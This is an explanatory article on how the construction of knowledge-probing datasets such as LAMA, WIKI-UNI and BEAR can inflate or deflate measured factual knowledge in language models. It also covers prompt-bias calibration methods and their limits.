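# Dataset construction artifacts in probing studies of language model knowledge

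## What a knowledge probe tests and how its dataset can mislead

A language model is a neural network that picks up facts as it learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. A knowledge probe tests which facts a given model has stored. Researchers mainly do this either by asking the model for a fact and checking its answer, or by looking for the fact in the numbers the network computes while it processes a sentence. Both methods need a dataset of test items with correct answers, and the choice of items can distort the score. Lopsided answers can raise the score of a model that has stored none of the facts, while awkward items can lower the score of a model that has stored many of them.

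### Cloze probes and the LAMA benchmark

Most of these tests start from fact triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). The public database Wikidata holds millions of facts in roughly this form. A cloze probe turns a triple into an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of Canada is ___", which the model must complete with the object.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), the benchmark that made this method standard. Under their definition, a model knows a fact if it can predict the hidden object in a sentence that expresses the fact. The part of LAMA that later work used most comes from Wikidata. It covers 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each, and the team wrote one sentence template per relation by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]".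 They kept only facts whose object is a single token, meaning one unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a common word. Each model ranked the same set of about 21,000 tokens, which all the tested models had in common. A model scores a point when it ranks the correct object first, and the benchmark averages these points within each relation and then across relations.

The best model at the time was BERT-large, a Google network with 340 million parameters, trained largely to fill in masked words. It ranked the correct object first in 32.3% of cases, compared with 22.03% for a rule that always gives the relation's most common answer. Its accuracy was 74.5% on the two one-to-one relations, which include capitals, and 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", it ranked Rome first and the correct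 answer, Florence, second, so it got no credit for the item.

Kalo and Fichtel (2022) qualified earlier LAMA results in *KAMEL*, pointing out that single-token answers are all frequent words, so LAMA's geographical answers tend to be countries and famous cities. Their benchmark covers 234 relations and allows answers of any length, including the names of villages. Models that reached an F1 score of 52.90% on LAMA reached only 17.62% on KAMEL (F1 combines the share of given answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are given). The drop can't be attributed to harder answers alone, because KAMEL also covers more obscure subjects and often requires several answers. Still, it shows how much an estimate of a model's knowledge depends on which facts are tested.

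Even for much stronger models, measured knowledge still depends on the choice of questions. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three recent model families write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a sample of the claims. Flagship models score above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but the check confirmed only 68.4% of the sampled claims. Nearly all the rest could be neither supported nor refuted using Wikipedia and selected web sources, so the gap comes mostly from claims that no benchmark had covered, some of which may be real knowledge. *Beyond Questions* (2026) proposes replacing fixed questions with prompts like "Tell me everything you know about Martin Luther King". Somebody still has to choose the subjects, though, and a model may leave out facts it has stored.

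### Reading facts off the network's activations

Researchers who look inside a model need some picture of its parts. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps, for each token, a long list of numbers called an activation. The activations pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a typical model, and each layer adds two updates to them. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the activation after layer ℓ is

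h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + attention update + MLP update.

The attention update brings in information from other tokens in the text. The update from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the layer, transforms each token's activation separately, and a lot of factual retrieval seems to happen there.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a language model's activations. To test whether the activations encode whether a sentence is true, a researcher feeds the model many sentences labeled "true" or "false", records the activations h_ℓ at one layer ℓ, and fits a formula ŷ = g(Wh_ℓ + b), where W and b are learned and g turns the result into a prediction. The language model stays fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) describes the probe's accuracy as a measure of how well a flat boundary separates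 the classes at that layer. High accuracy means that the information can be extracted from the activations, but, as Barez and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that the model uses it. Low accuracy can mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to find it. Because the probe itself also learns, researchers compare it with control tasks, where the labels are random.

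The logit lens needs no training. A transformer's final step multiplies the last activation by a matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, W_U h_ℓ, to show which tokens the model would output if its computation stopped there. An earlier layer may hold information in a format that this matrix cannot decode, so failing to find a token is only weak evidence that the layer lacks the information. A token that does appear may have no effect on the final answer.

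### Two-hop questions

Some probes test whether a model can chain facts together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) ask models to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer takes two facts in sequence: Johansson was born in 1984, and the 1984 Games took place in the United States. The question has the form g(f(x)), where x is the head entity (Johansson), f(x) is the bridge entity (1984) and g(f(x)) is the answer entity (the United States).

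A model that writes "1984" before answering shows an intermediate step, though that step may not have affected the answer. A model that answers immediately may have worked out the year internally, which researchers call latent reasoning. It may also have reached the answer without the year, because Johansson is American and her name often appears with "United States".

### Construction artifacts and the two errors they cause

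A construction artifact is a regularity that comes from how a dataset was built and changes the result without any change in what the model knows. The idea is older than knowledge probing. It became a serious worry in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, when *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) concluded that such regularities inflate scores because they are enough by themselves to solve large parts of the test sets.

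*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) formally defines an artifact as a feature of the input that correlates with the correct label in the dataset but would not do so in an ideal sample of the task. That definition suits classifiers, which learn the correlation from their training set, but it is a little narrow for knowledge probes. A cloze probe has no training set, and if most of its answers are the same word, a model can score better by favoring that word, without using any feature of the question. A wider definition would cover both cases.

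An artifact can produce a false positive, where a model passes a test without having the ability, or a false negative, where it fails despite having it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes the same point about tests of grammar, where shallow heuristics can imitate competence and task demands can hide it. False positives get more attention than false negatives in discussions of language models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the habit of treating every failed test as proof that the ability is missing.

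LAMA contains clear false negatives. For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, BERT-large ranked "Labour" first and "Labor" fifth, but the dataset accepts only "Labor". For what an English bulldog is a subclass of, it ranked "dogs" first and "dog" third, and the accepted answer was "dog". The top answers differed from the accepted ones only in spelling or number, so these items give little evidence of what the model knows about politics or animals.

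The choice of fact pairs can also make a two-hop test misleading. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports a clear trace of the bridge entity in a Llama 3 model when the task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, but none when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, even on questions the model answered correctly. A dataset containing only the film questions would have suggested that the model never goes through an intermediate step.

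Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT-large scoring better "does not mean it does so for the right reasons", since it could have learned which names tend to occur together. They also argued that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model knows, because another template might draw out more. But the score is a lower bound only if a model can't get points without knowing the facts.

### Ten questions about birthplaces

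To illustrate the false positive, suppose we test five imaginary models on the birthplaces of ten people. Seven were born in London and the other three in Paris, Dublin and Vienna. The table gives the models' scores.

| Birthplaces the model knows | What it answers otherwise | Score out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | London | 7 |
| Five, any of them | Nothing | 5 |
| Five, all of them London | London | 7 |
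| Five: two London and the three others | London | 10 |
| Three: Paris, Dublin and Vienna | London | 10 |

A model that has learned none of the facts and always answers London outscores one that has learned half of them and leaves the rest blank. If the second model answers London instead of leaving blanks, it scores between 7 and 10, depending on which five facts it has learned. In the third row, its ten answers are identical to those of the first model, so a reader with the full list of answers could not tell the two apart. A model could get a perfect score after learning only three of the facts.

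The same two models would score differently on a list of ten people born in ten different cities, one of them London. The model that always answers London would drop to 1, and the half-informed model that falls back on London would get 5 or 6.

No single question in the first list is faulty, since it is fair to ask where a Londoner was born. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) observes that artifacts in general are visible only in aggregate, so a person who checks items one at a time will pass every one.

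An artifact of this kind differs from noise, which is the variation in scores that comes from which items happen to be on the list. A model that knows half of all birthplaces and never guesses will score between 3 and 7 on about nine in ten random lists of ten people. With 1,000 people, it will nearly always score within about three percentage points of 50%. Adding questions reduces noise but doesn't remove the artifact. If the next thousand people come from the same source as the first ten, the model that always answers London will still score about 70%, and the narrower margin of error can make that score look more trustworthy.

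A dataset artifact also differs from training-data contamination, which means that a model's training text contained the test items themselves. Contamination can affect one model and not another, depending on what each was trained on. The rule "always answer London" has no training data, yet it still scores 7. The distinction is slightly blurred for knowledge probes, because the facts must appear somewhere in the model's training text. Kalo and Fichtel deliberately limit their items to facts that Wikipedia mentions. Contamination is harmful when a model completes a test sentence because it has memorised that exact sentence.

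### The inference behind a probing result

Every probing study that reports knowledge relies on the same short argument, whether or not it spells the argument out:

1. The model's score on these items is high.
2. Nothing but stored knowledge could produce a score that high on these items.
3. So the model has the knowledge.

The first premise is a measurement that anyone can repeat. The second is a claim about the items, and further testing on the same items cannot support it. Whether it is true depends on the dataset. In the birthplace example, it is false for the first list, where giving the same answer every time is enough, and far more plausible for the second. Researchers who study benchmarks would call this a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

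Inferring knowledge from a high probe score assumes that nothing but knowledge could have produced that score. Other explanations depend on the kind of probe. In a cloze probe, the model may favour one answer regardless of the question. A linear probe may have learned the task itself, and a model may answer a two-hop question by associating the head entity directly with the answer. Inferring that a model lacks knowledge requires a matching assumption, that only missing knowledge could have produced so low a score. This assumption fails for an item if the model answers "Labour" and the dataset accepts only "Labor".

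A control can refute the second premise but cannot confirm it. If a rule that ignores the subject scores 70%, the premise fails. If that rule scores 10%, the researcher has ruled out only that rule, so a model could still be guessing birthplaces from the sound of people's surnames. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* compares this to a medical test that rules out one ailment without showing that the patient is healthy.

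## High scores from skewed answer distributions

The wording of a prompt makes some answers likelier than others, whatever subject the prompt names. A language model can therefore behave as if it had a rule to answer "London" to every question about birthplaces, though it contains no such explicit rule. If the likelier answers are also common in the test set, the model scores points on subjects it has no information about.

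### How a guess comes out right

A test set's answer distribution is how often each possible answer is correct. A model's answer prior is the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers before it is given the question's subject. Prompt bias is the part of that prior that comes from the prompt's wording.

A simplified formula for how a model answers a prompt T about a subject s is

P(y | s, T) ∝ P(y | T) × E(y, s),

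where y is a possible answer, P(y | T) is the answer prior, and E(y, s) is the factor by which the subject makes y more or less likely. A correct answer without knowledge then comes about like this:

1. The builders of the dataset draw facts from a source in which some answers are far more common than others.
2. The prompt gives the model a prior that peaks at one answer, y*.
3. The model knows nothing about the subject, so E is roughly equal for all answers and the model outputs y*.
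4. The benchmark awards a point whenever y* is the correct answer. Over many unknown subjects, the model's score is simply the share of items whose answer is y*.

This takes both a skewed dataset and a biased prompt, and the two have to peak at the same answer.

Some relations in LAMA have very skewed answer distributions. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) reports that "Antarctica" is the answer to 72% of the items that ask which continent a place is on. It attributes this to random sampling from Wikidata, which turns up many obscure entries, including small islands near the Antarctic coast. BERT-large correctly answered "Antarctica" on the LAMA item that asks where Bailey Peninsula is, but that answer alone can't show whether the model had any information about the peninsula.

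### The same predictions on two different datasets

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) measured the skew in answers across all 41 Wikidata relations in LAMA. On average, the most common answer covers 22.04% of a relation's items, and the five most common cover 48.03%.

"Knowledgeable or Educated Guess? Revisiting Language Models as Knowledge Bases" (Cao et al., 2021) introduces WIKI-UNI, a test set with the same relations as LAMA but a uniform answer distribution within each relation. For each relation, Cao et al. sampled 50,000 triples with single-token objects from Wikidata, removed those whose object was missing from the model's vocabulary, and counted the facts for each remaining object. They then found the median count, randomly sampled that many facts for each object above it, and deleted every object below it. For example, if a relation's five possible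 answers have 500, 120, 40, 10 and 3 facts, the median is 40, so three answers remain with 40 facts each. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, roughly twice as many as LAMA, and a relation's five most common answers cover only 7.78% of its items.

BERT-large's predictions were similarly distributed on LAMA and WIKI-UNI. Its five most frequent predictions for a relation covered 57.93% of the items in LAMA and 52.18% in WIKI-UNI. Cao and colleagues also measured the correlation between how often the model predicted each answer on LAMA and on WIKI-UNI. It was above 0.8 for more than half of the relations, whether the prompts were handwritten, mined from text or found by automatic search. With the handwritten prompts, accuracy fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI.

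To find out where the predictions came from, Cao and colleagues used a content-free prompt, which replaces the subject with a meaningless token, in effect asking BERT to complete "___ was born in ___". The resulting answer prior correlated above 0.6 with the model's predictions on WIKI-UNI for more than half of the relations, with all three kinds of prompt. They call this "guided guessing", in which the model draws its answers from the prompt's prior and the subject has only a moderate influence.

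They also found that the prompts with the highest scores on LAMA were those whose priors were closest to LAMA's answer distribution. They measured this by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The handwritten prompts had a divergence of 12.27 and an accuracy of 30.36%, while the automatically searched ones had 10.27 and 40.36%. Some of the higher-scoring prompts don't express the right relation. On questions about where people worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.01% and "x was born in y" scored 40.25%. On questions about what kind of thing something is, changing "x is a y" to "x is a small y" raised the score from 30.15% to 52.60%.

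The citizenship example is weaker than it looks, because much of the gain in score probably comes from repairing the grammar. The prompt "x is y citizen" scored zero and "x returned to y" scored 43.58%, but the first prompt calls for a word like "French", and the dataset accepts only names of countries.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the earlier good results came mainly from prompts that happened to fit the dataset. This is a stronger claim than their evidence supports, for two reasons. First, their correlations compare how often the model gives each answer, but not which subjects it gives it for. A model that had learned a sixth of the facts and answered the rest from its prior would also produce high correlations. Second, the most common answer in WIKI-UNI covers 1.68% of a relation's items on average, so a model that ignored the subject could score no more than that. BERT-large scored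 about ten times as much, so it must have used some information about the subjects, even if only what their names look like.

The 14-point drop between the two sets also can't be attributed to skew alone, because WIKI-UNI may contain harder facts. LAMA's facts come from a collection whose makers had matched them to Wikipedia sentences, and BERT was trained on Wikipedia, whereas Cao and colleagues sampled theirs directly from Wikidata. WIKI-UNI is also uneven across relations. Wiland and colleagues point out that 7 of its 41 relations hold more than half of its items. Averaging within each relation first, and then across relations, keeps those seven from dominating the score.

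### What the prompt scores without the subject

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, tested directly how many points the prior can earn. They compared four types of prompt:

- the handwritten LAMA prompts
- LPAQA, a collection of mined and paraphrased prompts
- AutoPrompt, which searches for strings of tokens that raise accuracy on a training set of facts
- OptiPrompt, which tunes the prompt's internal vectors on the same training set, and so can absorb that set's regularities

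For each relation, the model chooses only among answers of the right type, such as religions or cities. This makes the task easier than the original LAMA test, so the scores are higher.

With the subject masked, BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90% in the prompt about religious affiliation. Xu and colleagues measured this kind of bias as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a model's answer distribution for masked prompts and a uniform distribution. The divergence is zero if all answers are equally likely. They found substantial bias for every prompt type in BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, a related model. The bias was strongest for the two prompt types tuned on training data, reaching about 0.6 for OptiPrompt. For RoBERTa-large, it was between 0.55 and 0.58 for every prompt type.

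Next they computed the score for giving the prompt's top answer to every question, whatever the subject. The table shows this score for BERT-base next to the model's ordinary accuracy (all in percent, averaged over relations).

| Prompt type | LAMA, ordinary | LAMA, favorite only | WIKI-UNI, ordinary | WIKI-UNI, favorite only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 37.1 | 5.23 | 20.0 | 1.05 |
| LPAQA | 38.1 | 6.36 | 19.7 | 1.70 |
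| AutoPrompt | 43.9 | 13.52 | 20.6 | 1.71 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.4 | 16.47 | 23.1 | 1.72 |

The answers OptiPrompt favors regardless of subject would alone score 16.47% on LAMA (coincidentally the same as BERT-large's accuracy on WIKI-UNI in the earlier study). The best possible constant answers would score about 22%, so OptiPrompt's reach most of the accuracy possible without using the subject.

Xu and colleagues' figure of 16.47 points for how much bias inflates OptiPrompt's accuracy is best treated as a rough estimate. The true inflation could be smaller, because the model may get some of those facts right without the bias, or larger, because the prior also favors the second and third most likely answers. The comparison between prompts is more convincing. OptiPrompt beats the handwritten prompts by 12.3 points on LAMA but by only 3.1 on WIKI-UNI, so most of its apparent advantage disappears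 without the skew.

In the same table, always guessing the answer that each handwritten prompt favors scores only 5.23%, because that answer is usually not the most common one in LAMA. Constant guessing therefore explains a good part of OptiPrompt's lead, but not much of the 37.1% that BERT-base scores with handwritten prompts.

### When the prior hides an answer

A strong prior can also make a model give the wrong answer when it has stored the right one. BERT-base answered "Christian" when asked for the religion of Albanians, while LAMA's answer is "Muslim". To remove this bias, Xu and colleagues subtracted the activation for the content-free prompt from the activation for the full question, and the model's answer changed to "Muslim".

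The formula above shows how this can happen. Suppose the prior is 90% for "Christian", as in the experiment, and 4% for "Muslim", and the word "Albanians" makes "Muslim" ten times as likely relative to "Christian". The weights are then 0.90 for "Christian" and 0.40 for "Muslim". The model still answers "Christian", and the test records the fact as missing, even though all the model's information about Albanians favors "Muslim".

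In the other examples, the model first called the goaltender Vladislav Tretiak a midfielder and the goaltender Tuukka Rask a forward, and named Intel as the developer of Apple's iChat. It got all three right after the correction. These are selected examples, and a correction that lowers the scores of common answers will also make some correct answers wrong. But on WIKI-UNI, the correction raised accuracy by 2.6 to 4.6 points for every combination of model and prompt type, so on this balanced set the prior had prevented more correct answers than it produced.

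The direction of the bias therefore depends on the dataset. The same prompt and model can score too high on LAMA and too low on WIKI-UNI.

### Whether a good prior is a kind of knowledge

One could object that a prior is a form of knowledge. Someone who guesses that an unfamiliar Polish priest is Catholic is using information about Poland, and will usually be right. By this argument, a model that has learned that most members of a class share an answer should get some credit for it on a test.

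The objection is right that such information can be true and useful. This is also a problem for measuring bias as distance from a uniform distribution. A well-informed model that doesn't know the subject should not assign every religion the same probability, since some have far more followers than others. Some of the divergence that Xu and colleagues measured might reflect these real differences.

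A benchmark made of fact triples is supposed to count how many facts about particular subjects a model has stored. But a model that has learned only that "Antarctica" is a relation's usual answer gets credit for hundreds of separate facts about islands and peninsulas by giving that answer every time. To test whether a model has learned more than the usual answer, a researcher can change the subject and check whether the answer changes correctly with it.

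Experiments on training show that a model can have one without the other. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They calculated the loss (the training measure of prediction error) of an ideal model that knows exactly how common each attribute value is but nothing about any individual. This "no knowledge baseline" equals the entropy of the answer distribution q,

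H = −Σ q(y) log q(y).

The models reached the baseline very early in training and stayed there for a time nearly proportional to the number of people. They began to learn which value belonged to which person only after that. In the early phase, they paid unusually little attention to the person's name when predicting an attribute. A model on this plateau has learned the overall distribution of values very accurately but almost nothing about individuals, and it would still score well on a skewed test set.

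LAMA's results differ sharply by type of relation. On one-to-one relations, Petroni and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer scores 1.78%, while BERT-large scores 74.5%, so common answers can't explain BERT-large's result. On many-to-many relations, the figures are 21.95% and 24.3%. BERT-large may know many of these facts, since the questions it answers correctly may not be the ones that the most common answer gets right, but its score is little evidence that it does.

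The answer frequencies that help a model score well on LAMA often don't match the world. The dataset overrepresents places in Antarctica, and Xu and colleagues report that "jazz" is the answer to over 70% of its items about genre. These skews come from how Wikidata was sampled. If the better prompts worked by drawing out true knowledge of a relation, a prompt about where people were born would be unlikely to do so well on questions about where they worked.

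Some guesses, like the one about the Polish priest, draw on more than the relation's usual answer but less than knowledge of the particular subject. Balancing the answers doesn't remove these guesses, because they vary with the subject.

### Newer models

The newest model Xu and colleagues tested was Llama 2 7B, from 2023. With handwritten prompts, it scored 51.9% on LAMA and 27.5% on WIKI-UNI. Removing the estimated bias lowered its LAMA score by 3.5 points, compared with 6.5 for BERT-large, and raised its WIKI-UNI score by 4.4. So Llama 2 had more factual knowledge than BERT-large and depended somewhat less on the skew, but it was still biased.

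No one seems to have published a repeat of the subject-masked LAMA test on the strongest current models. One obstacle is that the test needs token probabilities, which most companies don't provide for their closed models. The recent evidence comes from related tasks.

The closest match to a content-free prompt is an experiment by Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families strings of random letters and asked how many places in the alphabet the letters had been shifted to encode each string. Since the strings encoded nothing, all 26 shifts were equally plausible. Every model was clearly biased toward some shifts, and the pattern differed between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports extreme priors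 toward "yes" or "no" even in current reasoning models. Its baseline takes the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct, so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero however many of the correct answers are "yes".

In multiple-choice tests, a model's prior can depend on how famous the options are. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) changed only the wrong options for each question. When all three wrong options were more popular than the correct one, measured by Wikipedia page views, accuracy fell moderately in two of the strongest models of 2025, from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

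Their most striking figure deserves less weight because every wrong option in this setting is, by design, more popular than the correct one. On questions that five smaller models had answered correctly without options, 99.8% of errors went to a more popular option, but nearly any error would have. For Llama 3 8B, switching to the popular options left accuracy almost unchanged, at 45.5% compared with 44.9%.

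Current models also make errors on facts they can state when asked directly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% across eight setups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. The models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to associations so frequent in the training text that they outweigh the deciding fact, which resembles the case of the Albanians. This explanation is an interpretation of the models' answers, since the experiment did not examine their internal computation.

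The biggest change since BERT is that a chat model can decline to answer, whereas a cloze probe always takes the model's top-ranked token as its answer. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models from 2024, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, about 3,000 made-up subjects. For example, they asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in, and one answer was "United States". When told to reply with a single short phrase, the models gave a specific answer in 20.5% to 87.1% of cases, depending on the model. Without that instruction, the range was 0.1% to 37.8%. With an instruction to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, it was 0% to 3.9%.

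Size alone didn't remove the tendency to guess, since a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters still named an answer about 68% of the time under the short-phrase instruction. Lu and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of answer priors from that of how the models represent each relation. Still, the results suggest that requiring a short answer leads a model to make guesses it would not otherwise make. Allowing a model to decline might also lead it to withhold answers it would have got right. Questions about made-up subjects can't be used to measure how often that happens, because they have no correct answers.

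## Calibrated scoring and balanced answer sets

Researchers can keep the answer prior from affecting a knowledge score by correcting the model's probabilities before reading off its answer, or by building the test set so that favoring one answer earns almost no points. Many papers call the correction "calibration", which also has a quite different meaning in the same literature.

### Two meanings of calibration

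*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) compares a biased language model to a weighing scale that needs zeroing before use. Calibrating a model in this sense means estimating its bias toward each answer and removing it. In the statistical sense, a model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time.

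Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, measure statistical calibration as part of a benchmark called BELIEF. They sort a model's answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size, subtract accuracy from average confidence in each group, and average the ten differences. By this measure, BERT-base was overconfident by about 22 percentage points. Llama 2 7B was underconfident by 9 points, while the version tuned to follow instructions was overconfident by 21.

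A model can be calibrated in the statistical sense and still favor the same answer for every question. On LAMA's items about continents, 72% of the answers are "Antarctica", so a model that gave "Antarctica" a probability of 72% for every place would be perfectly calibrated in this sense without having any information about the places. Correcting for its prior would make its scores for all the answers equal.

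### Dividing by the answer prior

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3, mostly with prompts that contained a few solved examples. The model was biased toward answers that were frequent in the examples, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common in its training text. With four LAMA examples in the prompt, a small version of GPT-3 repeated one of their answers in 50.2% of cases, although one of those answers was correct in only 24.7%.

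Their correction has three steps:

1. Replace the subject with a content-free string, as in "N/A was born in".
2. Record the probability of each answer, averaged over a few such strings.
3. Divide each answer's probability for the real question by its content-free probability, and choose the answer with the highest ratio.

In the notation used earlier for a subject s and a prompt T, the score of an answer y is

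score(y) = P(y | s, T) / P(y | T).

The division cancels the prior and leaves only E(y, s), the subject's effect on the answer.

For example, suppose a model has to complete "Anna Huber was born in ___" with one of three cities (all the numbers are invented).

| Answer | Probability with the name | Probability with "N/A" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Paris | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
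| Vienna | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.00 |

Calibration changes the model's answer from "London" to "Vienna", because the name made Vienna three times as likely and London slightly less likely.

On LAMA, calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 23.5% to 30.1% when the prompt contained no examples. With eight examples, it made no real difference (63.8% before and 63.6% after), probably because the examples had already provided most of the same benefit. Zhao and colleagues also found that subtracting the content-free probability worked better than dividing by it when the answer could be any of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, probably because dividing by a very small probability magnifies any error in it.

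### Two variants of the correction

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, arrived at nearly the same rule from a different problem. One multiple-choice question asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the correct option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is also right but isn't on the list, leaving little for the rarer phrase. Their score, a form of pointwise mutual information, measures how much the question x raises the log probability of an option:

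PMI(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x_domain).

Here x_domain is a short neutral ending such as "because" or "the answer is:". A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so this method also ranks answers by their probability divided by a prior. With natural logarithms and the "N/A" probabilities as the prior, the scores in the birthplace example are −0.34, 0 and 1.10, and Vienna again has the highest score. The two methods differ mainly in the text used to obtain the prior.

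The correction with which Xu and colleagues fixed BERT's answer about the Albanians subtracts the content-free activation from the full one, both taken from the network's last layer:

v′ = v(s, T) − v(T).

The model then turns v′ into a score for each token. The output layer multiplies the activation by a matrix, so subtracting activations also subtracts the token scores. Those scores are log probabilities plus a constant shared by all tokens, so the highest-scoring answer is the one whose log probability rose most, as in the other two methods. The match isn't exact for BERT because its output layer also adds a fixed amount for each token, which the subtraction leaves in place.

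The correction removed most of the differences between prompts. On LAMA, BERT-base's score fell from 49.7% to 34.1% with OptiPrompt's tuned prompts and from 37.1% to 32.4% with the handwritten ones, so OptiPrompt's lead shrank from 12.6 points to 1.7. Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to lucky guesses that no longer succeed, citing as evidence that up to about 90% of the newly wrong answers with the tuned prompts were on items whose correct answer the prompt had favored. But a correction of this kind mainly removes correct answers that the prompt favored, whether the model guessed them or knew them, so we can't tell from this figure how many were guesses.

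### When the correction misleads

The choice of content-free string is arbitrary, but it can change the result. In the birthplace example, suppose the placeholder "the" gave the three cities probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. The ratios would then be 0.83, 4.00 and 0.86, and the calibrated answer would be "Paris". Zhao and colleagues tried nine strings on the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. All nine improved on the uncalibrated accuracy of 66.5%, but accuracy was only 69.1% with "the", compared with 79.4% with "the man."

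A placeholder can also carry meaning. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes this problem in tests that ask whether one text follows from another. If "N/A" fills both slots, the two texts are identical, and the model leans toward answering that the second follows from the first. Dividing by this "prior" then adds a bias to the scores on real questions.

Recent small models show the same weakness. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 items of a balanced yes-or-no test and so scored 50%. Content-free calibration, which estimates the bias from placeholder inputs, reached only 55.9%, and its estimates varied widely between placeholders. A single threshold, fitted to labeled items from 29 of the test's 30 structures and applied to the remaining one, reached 81.0%. The model therefore had information that its answers did not show, but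 recovering it required real questions with known answers. The fitted threshold carried over only partly to other phrasings.

Dividing by the prior can also correct too much. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that an answer that fits many questions gets an artificially low score, because its prior is high for good reason. If 70% of the people in a test really were born in London, "London" would be the best guess for Anna Huber in the example, and calibration would replace it with a worse one. For a test set with answer distribution q, the rule that gets the most answers right is to maximize

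q(y) × P(y | s, T) / P(y | T),

assuming the probabilities are sound. This reduces to simple division only when q is uniform. Calibrated scoring is therefore the best rule for a balanced test set, and on a skewed one it gives up points that even an honest, well-informed guesser would get.

The results of Holtzman and colleagues fit this. They also tested a rule that picks the option the model finds most likely without seeing the question. With the largest GPT-3, this rule got 36.2% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with about four options each, so the model's prior favored the correct answer more often than chance. Mutual information scoring lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy from 73.5% to 63.3%. On OpenBookQA, another science test with four options, the rule got only 10.6%, far below the 25% expected by chance, and mutual information scoring raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%.

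Holtzman and colleagues attribute gains like this to ability that ordinary scoring had hidden. Some of the OpenBookQA gain might instead be an artifact of how the dataset's options were written. If the correct option is usually one of the less likely phrases, a scoring rule that penalizes likely phrases will raise accuracy even for a model that ignores the question.

### Balanced answers and a wider answer range

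Wiland and colleagues built BEAR so that a model scores very low if it always favors the same answer. The standard version has 7,731 items in 60 relations, and within each relation every answer is correct equally often. The model scores whole statements rather than filling in a blank. For the capital of Uganda, these include "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu" and "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and the one it gives the highest log-likelihood counts as its answer. This allows answers of several tokens and lets researchers compare models like BERT with models that only predict the next word.

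Random choice would score 4.7% on BEAR. BERT-large scored 19.9%, and Llama 2 13B, the best of the 22 models tested, scored 66.9%. These scores are averages over three templates per relation, and accuracy can vary greatly between templates. BERT-base's accuracy on capitals dropped by about 80% when the template referred to a country's "governmental seat" instead of its capital, while the Llama 2 models showed no drop.

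BEAR balances the answers but doesn't calibrate the scores. "Buenos Aires" may be more likely than "Thimphu" in any sentence about capitals, and the ranking doesn't correct for that difference. Because the answer set is balanced, a model can't score many points by favoring answers with a high prior probability, but that preference can still make it rank a wrong answer above the correct one. BEAR therefore protects against false positives better than against false negatives.

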